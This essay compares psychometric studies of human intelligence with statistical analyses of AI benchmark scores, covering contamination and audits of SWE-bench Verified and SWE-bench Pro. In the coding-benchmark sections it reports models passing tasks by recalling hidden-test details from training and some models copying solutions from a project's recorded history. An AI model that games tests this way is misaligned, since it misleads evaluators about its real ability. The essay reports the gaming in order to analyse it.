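AI researchers have begun to analyse models' benchmark scores the way psychologists analyse people's test scores. The first studies found different numbers of factors. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The following year Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one dominant factor, which accounted for 66% of the variation. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac thought this factor reflected achievement more than intelligence, because it resembled the crystallized ability that people gain from education.

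Later studies mostly agree on one large factor. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Krakauer had complete scores on five benchmarks for 19 models, and the main component accounted for 90%. (A component is a weighted sum of scores chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible, and for this purpose it is much like a factor.)

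These figures are larger than the 40 to 50% typical for people. But a population of models differs from a population of people in ways that inflate correlations, so the larger figures don't necessarily mean that models have more general intelligence than people do, in the sense that their abilities are more strongly correlated.

### Newer and larger models are better at everything

Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Spearman adjusted the boys' ranks for age to avoid this problem. Release date has a similar effect on models, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks in its database rank models, and found a median correlation of 0.73 among pairs with enough models in common. It warns that the correlations depend heavily on how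 many years of models a benchmark covers.

Krakauer removed the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by date and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. The main component's share of the variation then fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive. So progress over time explains some of the general factor but far from all of it.

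He also divided the models into four periods, to see whether the general factor had changed. These are his results for four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming:

| Period | Models | Variation due to main component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

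Krakauer explains this by saying that in the second period all the companies were building larger versions of similar models, and that they later specialised, for instance in models that reason step by step or use tools. This is plausible, but the last figure is very weak evidence for it. To see what chance alone would produce, he shuffled the scores to remove any real correlation. With seven models, the main component of the shuffled scores still reached 64% about one time in twenty. It would do so more often with only four models, so the 64% doesn't show that there was a general factor in the last period, let alone that it had weakened. Krakauer himself treats this result as descriptive.

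The two middle periods are a better comparison. On five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the main component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. He found no second component larger than chance would produce in any of his analyses. If the general factor did weaken in 2024, we can't tell from these data what took its place.

Krakauer argues that beneath the general factor there are trade-offs, and models better at one thing tend to be worse at another. After he removed the main component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative and the average was −0.24. But most of this follows from the arithmetic, because the main component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on others, and with five benchmarks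 this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. The pairs that still correlated positively are more informative, such as competition mathematics and PhD-level science (0.59) and school mathematics and programming (0.53).

Differences in size between language models can also make their skills correlate. If two skills each correlate at 0.8 with size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Size then explains the correlation, as g does in Spearman's model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. He built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities and measurement error determine the scores. He fitted it to results from a public leaderboard of language models. His model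 described the data more economically than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that use size but ignore measurement error.

This doesn't mean that the general factor was an illusion. If larger models are better at everything because they are larger, then size is a common cause of the kind psychologists have been looking for in people, although it isn't an ability. Whether we should adjust for size depends on what we want to know. If we want to predict how a model will do on a new benchmark, it makes sense to use its size as evidence. But to find out whether getting better at mathematics also makes a model better at law, we have to compare models of similar size.

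The companies also train their models on much of the same text from the internet, and they know which benchmarks their customers look at. Both make scores rise together even without a single underlying ability. Psychologists would have this problem on the same scale if most children went to the same school and were taught the test there.

### One ability, or many trained at once

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the scores behind the ECI. The main component accounts for about half of the variation, and all its weights are positive. A second, much smaller component is on the borderline of what random data would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at long computer tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. This component is the "Claudiness" of the title. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's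 Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI compares two explanations of the general component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and when developers improve it, models get better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, which all improve because customers want them all and companies pay for the work on each. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. The contingent explanation has no close parallel among the four explanations of the general component in people, since nobody designs people to meet customer demand.

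The second component is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming and other long computer tasks, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence isn't strong. The component is barely larger than would be expected by chance, and Epoch had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models.

In the deep world, a model's high ECI is a good reason to expect it to succeed at tasks that no benchmark covers. In the contingent world, this is true only if the developers also trained the model for those tasks.

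Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks and checking whether the scores still follow the general component. But outsiders don't know which tasks are unusual for a model, because they don't know what it saw in training. Developers could run a better experiment by training copies of one model on different skills and measuring how much each copy's other skills improve. This would resemble the training studies on working memory, except that the subjects would start out identical and the developers would control everything they learned.

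### The tests decide what can appear

Factor analysis can find an ability only if the tests require it. Haznitrama and colleagues found a strong common factor in the benchmarks they analysed, but when they gave models a picture version of Raven's matrices, the scores barely correlated (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. The scores correlated at 0.87 with those on ARC-AGI-2, which also consists of abstract visual puzzles. Both figures come from very few models, only six for ARC-AGI-2. Still, they suggest that a collection of benchmarks with more visual puzzles might have had a second factor.

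The same is true of the test-takers. In August 2026, researchers tried to extend the ECI to place people on the same scale as models. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but do little better than guessing on PhD-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can fit both results, because on a single scale a test-taker who is ahead on one benchmark should, apart from errors, be ahead on all of them.

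The researchers therefore gave each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark puts its own weights on the four, and being strong in one can make up for being weak in another. People entered as groups, ranging from average people to committees of experts. A computer looked for the four abilities that best explained the scores, and the researchers named them afterwards, based on the benchmarks that depended most on each:

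| Ability | Where the best models stood |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every group of people |
| Agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-and-answer tests | Unknown, because nobody had tested recent models on them |

The second row probably reflects broad recall more than skill at doing science. On one set of chemistry questions, experts in the field got 43% right and the best model 81%.

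The four abilities predicted the held-back scores much better than a single ability did, which is good evidence that one scale isn't enough for people and models together. The evidence for these particular four is weaker. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six per test-taker, and at first each run of the analysis produced different abilities. The runs settled on one set only after the researchers added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists at all four abilities, and that each new model in a family tends to be better than the last. Both assumptions make the abilities rise together, so the results aren't independent evidence of a positive manifold. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed people differently, and in those four the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence.

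This is consistent with the studies that found one main factor among models. Factor analysis detects only differences between test-takers, so the number of factors depends on who takes the tests. Nearly all the models in Epoch's data can read a page of text, and none has to remember where it hid food, so these abilities do little to distinguish the models. If crows could take the tests too, both abilities would vary among the test-takers and affect the results.

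## Whether a rising score means rising intelligence

Factor analysis compares test-takers with each other, but to find out whether a person, a generation or a series of AI models has become more intelligent, we have to compare scores from different times. A higher score may mean more intelligence, or it may mean that the test-taker has got used to this kind of question, has seen some of the answers, or has taken an easier test. If intelligence can improve, a measure of it has to distinguish real improvement from these other causes.

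### The Flynn effect

During the twentieth century, people in many countries scored higher on IQ tests with each generation. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Ordinary IQ scores don't show the rise, because testers set the average of every new comparison group to 100. But someone who scores 100 against today's group might score 106 against the group from twenty years ago.

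*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that IQ scores have risen worldwide by two to four points per decade, with gains about twice as large on tests of fluid ability as on tests of crystallized ability. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* gives three points per decade for the United States and seven or eight for some other countries. Three points per decade is 30 points in a century, so an average American of the 1920s would score about 70 against a modern group. Psychologists treat a score that low as a possible sign of intellectual disability. Hardly anyone believes that half the population was at or below that level a hundred years ago, so at least part of the gain must reflect something other than rising intelligence.

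*To g or Not to g?* examines children aged 7 to 15 from a long-running study of twins in Louisville. Comparing versions of the test showed larger gains on the nonverbal part, but comparing birth cohorts showed slightly larger gains on the verbal part. Scores have stopped rising in some places. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* lists a slowdown in the United States, stagnation in Australia, and reports of falling scores in Norway, the United States and Austria. Yet its own Austrian data, from 2005 to 2018, show rising scores, so even the direction of change can depend on the tests and people studied.

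Scores on different subtests can also change by very different amounts. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* followed the scores of Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers. Between 1992 and 2007, letter sequencing rose by 0.39 IQ points a year, or about 6 points in total, and verbal arithmetic rose by 2.37 a year, or about 36 in total. Among the three subtests with data up to 2016, verbal fluency rose by 0.32 points a year while verbal analogies fell by 0.30. The sample was only about 200 people, and a change in who applied for these jobs could have moved the scores. But it is hard to see how one underlying ability could have produced all these changes.

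### What the gains should look like if g had risen

We can make that intuition exact with the earlier model of four tests, whose loadings on g were 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. To compare generations, the model needs one more number for each test:

xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢg + sᵢ

νᵢ is the expected score on test i for a person whose g is at the starting average. Measurement invariance requires νᵢ and λᵢ to be the same in both generations, so that two people with the same g have the same expected score no matter when they were born. If invariance holds, and the specific parts still average zero, the average gain on each test is its loading times the rise in g. A rise of 10 points in g should produce the gains in the second column. The last column shows a different set of invented gains.

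| Test | Loading | Gain if g rises by 10 points | Another possible set of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | | 26 | 26 |

The total score rises by 26 points in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart. But no single rise in g fits the last column, because test 1 implies a rise of 2.5 points and test 4 implies a rise of 30. The younger generation must therefore do better on test 4 than equally able people did before, perhaps because such puzzles have become familiar.

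In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) used five data sets to check whether tests measure ability in the same way across generations. Three were Dutch and covered Wechsler's adult test from 1967 to 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995, and a children's test from 1982 to 1993. The other two came from earlier studies by other researchers. Measurement invariance did not hold between the generations. Some subtests, though not all, had a uniform bias, meaning that one generation had an advantage of the same size at every level of ability.

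This result means we can't assume that a gain in IQ points is an equal gain in intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence stayed the same. In the example, someone who trusts test 1 will conclude that g rose a little, and someone who trusts test 3 will conclude that it rose by 10 points. To choose between them, we would need to know which test's scores still mean what they did before, and we can't learn that from the scores alone.

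Some data pass the check. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* found that German students' scores on a test of reasoning with figures fell by about five points in a decade. The test was fully invariant across the three groups of students, and the researchers interpret the fall as a real change in ability. That is reasonable, but invariance doesn't quite prove it. If students tried less hard in 2022, and this lowered their scores most on the items that depend most on the ability, the data would look the same.

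*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that as scores in Austria rose, the positive manifold (the positive correlations between tests) grew weaker. If everyone's g had risen by the same amount, these correlations would not have weakened, so something else must have changed too. For instance, people may have begun to specialise more.

### How much a year of school adds

Schooling is a better test case than the passing of generations, because researchers can compare people of the same generation who had different amounts of it. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* describes Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob's meta-analysis of the best studies, which covered 142 effects from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people. The meta-analysis found that an extra year of education adds about one to five IQ points.

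The range is wide because the studies used three designs. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* lists the result for each:

| What researchers compared | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Children who started school a year earlier or later because of their birthday | 5.23 points |
| People who had to stay in basic education longer and people who did not | 2.06 points |
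| People with an additional year of higher education and people without it | 1.20 points |

The first design compares children who are only weeks apart in age but were born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school, so the older children have had an extra year of school. The second uses reforms such as Norway's, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Birthdays and reforms have nothing to do with how bright a child is, so both designs come close to an experiment.

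The third design is much weaker because people aren't assigned to university by their birthday. It usually compares people who had the same score before some of them went to university, but no test is perfectly reliable. Suppose that future students average 110, that everyone else averages 95, and that the test has a reliability of 0.8 within each group. If one person from each group scores 105, the best estimate of the future student's true level is 110 − 0.8 × 5 = 106, because a score below the group's average is partly bad luck. The best estimate for the other person is 95 + 0.8 × 10 = 103. If both take another test after three years, we should expect the student to score three points higher even if university had no effect. That would look like a gain of one point a year, close to the 1.20 in the table. As its title indicates, *A formal model* finds a smaller effect of higher education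 after allowing for reliability.

The two stronger designs leave little doubt that school raises IQ scores, but the yearly gains can't simply be added up. Twelve years at 5.23 points each would total 63 points, the difference between an average person and someone with severe learning difficulties. The 5.23-point gain applies to children who have just started school, and there is no reason to expect the same gain in every later year.

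### Does school raise g or particular skills?

Schools teach vocabulary and arithmetic, and IQ tests cover both. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes school as training mainly knowledge and procedures, but also suggests how it could improve reasoning. Pupils may learn better strategies and test-taking skills, or school may demand more of their memory and reasoning than a job would, and so improve both.

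Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested whether education is linked to gains in general intelligence (g) or in particular skills. They used data on 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and ten varied tests at age 70. They compared a model in which education affects g, and through g all ten test scores, with models in which education affects individual test scores directly. Education was associated with better scores in particular skills, not with higher g.

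The same reasoning applies to the Flynn effect, since a rise in g should raise scores on every test in proportion to that test's loading on g. The evidence comes from only one sample, of people who had left school half a century before the second set of tests and had not been randomly assigned to more or less education. Still, it suggests that school can raise a person's IQ by several points without raising g, which psychologists consider the core of intelligence.

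Whether a score gain from schooling counts as an increase in intelligence depends on the definition. Someone who defines intelligence as g will say no. For Cattell, knowledge and practised skills were one of the two kinds of general ability, so more schooling would make people more intelligent in that sense. On Legg and Hutter's definition, anything that helps an agent achieve more goals in more environments counts, and reading surely helps. For Chollet, the answer would depend on whether an educated person also learns new things with less practice, given what they already know.

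Studies of working memory training give a clearer negative result, because people improved only at what they practised. Their scores would have risen a lot if they had been tested on the exercises. School has effects beyond the classroom, perhaps because a year of it lasts longer than a few weeks of exercises or because it is more varied.

### Contamination and choosing what to publish

Language models train on much of the public internet, which includes many of the benchmarks that developers later use to test them. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may have memorised the answers. Even if it has not, it has an advantage, like a student who saw the exam paper in advance.

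Contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions, can raise its score much as practising a test can raise a person's, and it can be harder to notice. Kearns cites studies in which models' scores shifted drastically when researchers rephrased questions or changed the names in arithmetic problems. A person who can solve an arithmetic problem can usually still solve it when the names change.

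Developers can also raise a score by choosing what to test and report. Suppose a model's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of two points. A company that tests ten equally good versions and publishes only the best result will gain about three points on average. Kearns reports that companies' selective publication has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers.

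Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, give two examples involving large companies. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company's Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI advertised its o3 model with a high score on FrontierMath, a benchmark made by Epoch AI and paid for by OpenAI. The two companies kept the funding secret until the release, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Branford and Kraft think such deals undermine the whole idea of evaluation. The arrangement was bad, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, and Branford and Kraft acknowledge that widespread misconduct is hard to prove.

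### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

The best-documented case concerns SWE-bench, a programming test. When volunteers fix a bug in open-source software, the bug report and the fix usually remain public. SWE-bench gives a model the report and the code from before the fix. The model edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works.

Some of the original tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers for each task. It kept 500 and published them as SWE-bench Verified. Reporting a score on this test became a standard part of announcing a new model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

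OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the hidden tests required details that the task description didn't ask for. One test looked for a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

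OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it examined, but those were the tasks most likely to have faults. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of the full 500, which is still enough to explain much of the slowdown. A programmer who solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%, so models at 81% had almost nothing left to gain by getting better at programming, even though they were still failing about a fifth of the tasks.

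A model can get past that limit if it already knows what the hidden tests check for. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter name that the description doesn't make clear. The model's written reasoning shows it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds per task. All three could reproduce parts of the original repairs or descriptions for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's ID number.

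OpenAI concluded that gains on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development. Its evidence supports this conclusion for scores near the top. The evidence doesn't show how much of the earlier rise came from memory, because OpenAI showed that models had seen some of the tasks in training but didn't measure how much this affected the total score.

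### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the test's public part as 731 tasks in four programming languages, while the older test used only one. OpenAI had found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete repair.

Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher checked their conclusions, which left 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

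The best score on this test had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is fast for a benchmark that was supposed to last. The score is also suspicious. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed some of them, at least 105 by the engineers' count and at least 56 by the agents' count. Some of these passes may be harmless, since some broken tasks have lenient tests that accept incomplete repairs as well as correct ones. Others may come from lucky guesses or memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied the solution from the project's recorded history.

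But the faults can't account for the whole rise. Even if models had failed every broken task at the start and passed every one at the end, that would explain at most 34 of the 57 percentage points. The other 23 must come from tasks that the engineers did not reject. Copying could have helped on those tasks too, so this isn't proof that models got better at programming. Still, a flawed benchmark can contain evidence of progress, because a fault that stays the same distorts the trend in scores only if models get better at exploiting it, even though it makes the scores themselves misleading.

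### What benchmarks offer as evidence of validity

A benchmark with no faulty questions and no leaked answers could still measure the wrong thing. In 2025, Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Branford and Kraft report that more than half of these either didn't define what they were meant to measure or used a contested definition. Slightly less than half reported no support for their construct validity.

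"Some" is a lenient standard, because the review accepted either empirical evidence or a written justification. But a missing justification doesn't make a test invalid. Nobody has shown that the undocumented benchmarks predict less than the documented ones, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they call many benchmarks largely useless on these grounds.

The problems are often more basic in tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular tests. In a simulated airline's booking system, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, presumably because leaving the bookings alone was the right result, so a score of 38% there shows no more ability than a score of zero. Many of these tests also use a language model to play the customer. In another study that Caban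 cites, replacing one simulated customer with another changed agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points, so a new model's five-point gain may be due only to an easier simulated customer.

### Four defences and what they miss

The most obvious defence is to keep the questions secret, as ARC Prize does with the games it uses for official results, which makes memorising much harder. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes. So many people could find faults in SWE-bench because it was public. Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the questions, which is why the FrontierMath agreement mattered.

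Another is to write new questions after a model has finished training. The model can't have seen them, but we then have to show they are as hard as the old ones, which brings back the problem of linking different tests. Once somebody publishes the new questions, later models can also train on them. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, and concedes that this takes a lot of resources.

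Researchers can also change the old questions slightly. Suppose a model solves 90% of a set of published problems, but only 75% when the names and numbers are different. A drop of 15 points sounds modest. But if the model always gets memorised problems right and solves 75% of the others, and m is the share it has memorised, then

0.90 = m + (1 − m) × 0.75

which gives m = 0.6. The model has memorised 60% of the problems, and the drop is small only because it could have solved most of them anyway. This calculation assumes that the changed problems are no harder than the originals. And a model that has practised thousands of problems of the same type will pass the changed version too, without being able to solve any other type.

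The last defence is to use many tests. Kearns points out that even if each benchmark has problems, the average of many separate measurements should be more reliable than any one of them. This works as far as the errors are independent. If each of n tests has an error with variance σ², and any two errors correlate at ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each of 20 tests has an error of 10 points and the errors are uncorrelated, the error of the average is only 2.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is 5.8 points, and adding more tests could never bring it below 5.5. Models' errors probably do correlate, because the same training text contains many benchmarks and the same companies want to do well on all of them. Tests are therefore most useful together when different people built them from different material, and when developers don't advertise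 at least some of them.

### What would count as real improvement

For both people and machines, it helps to check separately whether an improvement is real and whether it is general. It is real if the test-taker also does better on new questions of the same kind. If someone practises pattern puzzles for a month and gets better at solving ones they have never seen, their improvement is real, even if they are no better at anything else.

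To show that an improvement is general, we would need gains on kinds of task the test-taker hasn't practised. If g improved, the gains should be larger on tests that depend more on g, and people with the same g should get the same scores before and after the improvement. The gains should also last after the training stops. On several tests, the Flynn effect doesn't meet the condition that people of equal ability get equal scores. Schooling produces real gains, but in the one study described here they don't follow the pattern expected for g. Working-memory training fails because its gains don't spread to other kinds of task.

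A model's improvement is real if its scores rise by similar amounts on published questions, on altered versions of them and on questions written after its training. By that standard, at least some recent progress looks real, since models have also improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3's secret games. It is harder to show that the improvement is general, because outsiders rarely know which tasks a model hasn't practised. The most convincing experiment would be to train copies of one model on different skills, if the developer published a full list of what went into the training and let someone else choose the tests.

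## Whether the measures predict anything outside the tests

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of intelligence, so they have usually defended their tests by pointing to what the scores predict. A school or an employer can check a prediction without settling what intelligence is. In 1924 Terman praised the tests for bringing psychology "down from the clouds", and in 1973 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein described his science's virtue as "pragmatic predictiveness". Akbay quotes both in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* and argues that the field could carry on without a theory of what the scores measure because the tests were useful.

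A test can predict well without measuring any one thing. Some employers give applicants a questionnaire about their past and award points for the answers that good workers have tended to give. By the estimates below, these questionnaires predict job performance slightly better than intelligence tests do, but nobody thinks the points measure a single quantity. An accurate measurement can also be a poor predictor. A tape measure gives a person's height almost perfectly, but height is little help in predicting who will be a good accountant. A successful prediction shows that a score is useful, but it is evidence about intelligence only if we have some reason to think that intelligence produces the outcome.

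### School results

IQ typically correlates with school grades at about 0.5. Akbay doesn't accept school achievement as an independent check, because Binet designed his scale to find children who would struggle in ordinary classes. Binet also wanted the scores to agree with outside criteria such as teachers' assessments. If testers choose tasks because good pupils do well on them, we should expect good pupils to get high scores. Akbay quotes the psychologist Ken Richardson, who called test construction "a reformatting exercise" that turns teachers' rankings into test rankings.

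Lubinski, in *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*, collects evidence that test scores often predict what children do decades later, which agreement with today's teachers doesn't guarantee. Some 12-year-olds did as well on a college entrance exam as the average college-bound school leaver. They could complete a full high school course in three weeks, and later earned doctorates at ten times the usual rate. Children with even higher scores did so at twenty times the usual rate. In a 1928 study, children with IQs of around 165 learned more between the ages of 8 and 11 than children with IQs of around 145, who were themselves far ahead of their classmates. Lubinski concludes that more ability helps at every level.

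Doctorates aren't an entirely independent check either. Universities often select students with exams that resemble IQ tests, so IQ scores predict doctorates partly because people who do well on such tests are more likely to be admitted.

### Job performance and the correction for range restriction

Supervisors' ratings of job performance are further removed from schooling. A 1998 summary of hiring research by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) put it at 0.31. Most of the difference comes from one statistical correction.

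Schmidt and Hunter took their figure from the US Employment Service's studies of jobs of medium complexity, where the average correlation was 0.28. Hunter had raised it in two steps. First he applied half of Spearman's correction, dividing by the square root of the reliability of supervisors' ratings, which he took to be 0.60. That gives 0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36. (He didn't correct for errors in the test, because an employer has to use the test with its errors.)

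He then raised 0.36 to 0.51 to correct for range restriction. If a firm hires only people with high scores, its workers all have similar scores, and the small differences between them predict little. The correlation would be higher among all the applicants. The size of the correction depends on U, the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. If a firm hires the half of its applicants with the highest test scores, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6, so U is 1.67.

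Hunter used a U of 1.5. But the employers in these studies had not used the test to choose their workers. They had hired on other grounds, which narrowed the range of test scores only as far as those grounds correlated with the test. Suppose a firm hires the better half of its applicants by an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test. The standard deviation of the test scores falls only to

√(1 − 0.5² × (1 − 0.6²)) = 0.92

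and U is 1.09. Sackett and colleagues calculate that a U of 1.5 would require a hiring method that correlated at least 0.8 with the test, and the highest correlations they could find between different kinds of hiring method were around 0.5. Hunter had reached 1.5 by treating the applicants for each job as if they varied as much as the workers in all the jobs together.

Sackett and colleagues therefore left this correction out, included jobs of every complexity, and added two European collections of studies. The resulting average was 0.31. With a larger correction for errors in the ratings and a modest one for range restriction, they get 0.36, which is still well below 0.51.

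Other researchers objected that the range of test scores can narrow a good deal even when nobody used the test to hire. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) agree in a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, that this can happen, but only if the hiring method correlated above 0.7 with the test and accepted no more than one applicant in ten. They find it implausible that the average study met those conditions. Their reply seems strong, although leaving out the correction altogether probably makes 0.31 slightly too low.

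The true figure may also have changed. The follow-up reports an analysis of 113 studies from this century, which found an average correlation of 0.16 before corrections and 0.23 after them. It suggests that fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, where doing a job well includes getting on with colleagues.

Lubinski quotes a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors that calls general mental ability "by far the best single predictor of important outcomes". That no longer looks right for job performance. Interviews with a fixed set of questions top the revised list at 0.42, and ability tests come fifth, or twelfth using the newer figure. Sackett and colleagues still consider ability a very strong predictor in settings where people mainly have to learn, such as universities and job training, but they add that nobody has yet rechecked the training results for the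 same overcorrection.

### What the correlation means for two candidates

Suppose an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher test score. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance that this person is also the better worker is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation. The last column below is for a pair in which one applicant has an IQ of 130 and the other an IQ of 100.

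| Correlation | Chance for a random pair | Chance for IQs of 130 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 67% | 80% |
| 0.31 | 60% | 68% |
| 0.23 | 57% | 63% |

A correlation of 0.31 between test scores and job performance is a weak basis for choosing between two people, but it is more useful to an employer who hires many. Workers hired from the top tenth of a large pool by test score would perform, on average, about half a standard deviation above the pool's mean.

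The correlation of 0.31 is an average over very different workplaces. In about one in ten, the correlation is probably below 0.13. The test also adds little to what other hiring methods predict. Sackett and colleagues combined six common hiring methods, including an ability test, and found a correlation with performance of 0.61. Without the ability test, it was 0.56. By the older estimates, dropping the test would have lowered the correlation from 0.66 to 0.46.

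### Predicting one benchmark from the others

For AI models, most studies of prediction use one benchmark to predict another. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asks whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that other benchmarks don't. Zhu used scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026 for 421 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. The four that imitate paid work are a test of work in a computer terminal, two tests of carrying out a customer's requests, and GDPval. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, with a pass mark for each, about an hour before collecting the data.

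Zhu first checked whether the economic benchmarks form a separate factor and found that they don't. The usual rule is to keep a factor only if it is larger than the corresponding factor in random data. The largest factor had a size of 9.53, against 1.79 for random data, and the next had a size of 0.91, against 1.57, so only the first is kept. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in that factor.

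Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or three factors extracted from them. With ridge regression, the linear method that fitted best, the results were:

| | Plain average | Three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 77% | 81% |
| Typical error, in standard deviations | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) for scores with a variance of 1. The gain was clear for three of the four benchmarks and uncertain for the fourth.

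The advantage reverses with two methods that predict by sorting cases through a series of yes-or-no splits. With these, the plain average does better by 0.23 and 0.18. Both methods fitted the data worse, and 96 examples are few to train them on, so the reversal may have more to do with the methods than with the benchmarks. Still, a small advantage that depends on the choice of method isn't strong evidence that there are several abilities.

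The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than a single number did, by 0.048 on average, so the result isn't evidence for a special economic ability either. A single number seems to lose a little information across the benchmarks. Zhu recommends running a predictive test alongside factor analysis because the two can lead to different conclusions, as they did here.

When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the predictors, which made the hidden score easier to predict. All twelve scores also come from one leaderboard, so this is like predicting a child's vocabulary score from the rest of Wechsler's test. Zhu acknowledges that the results don't show whether any of the scores predict performance on real professional tasks. ADeLe's demand levels have the same limit, since researchers have used them to predict answers to benchmark questions.

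### From the Epoch scale to time horizons

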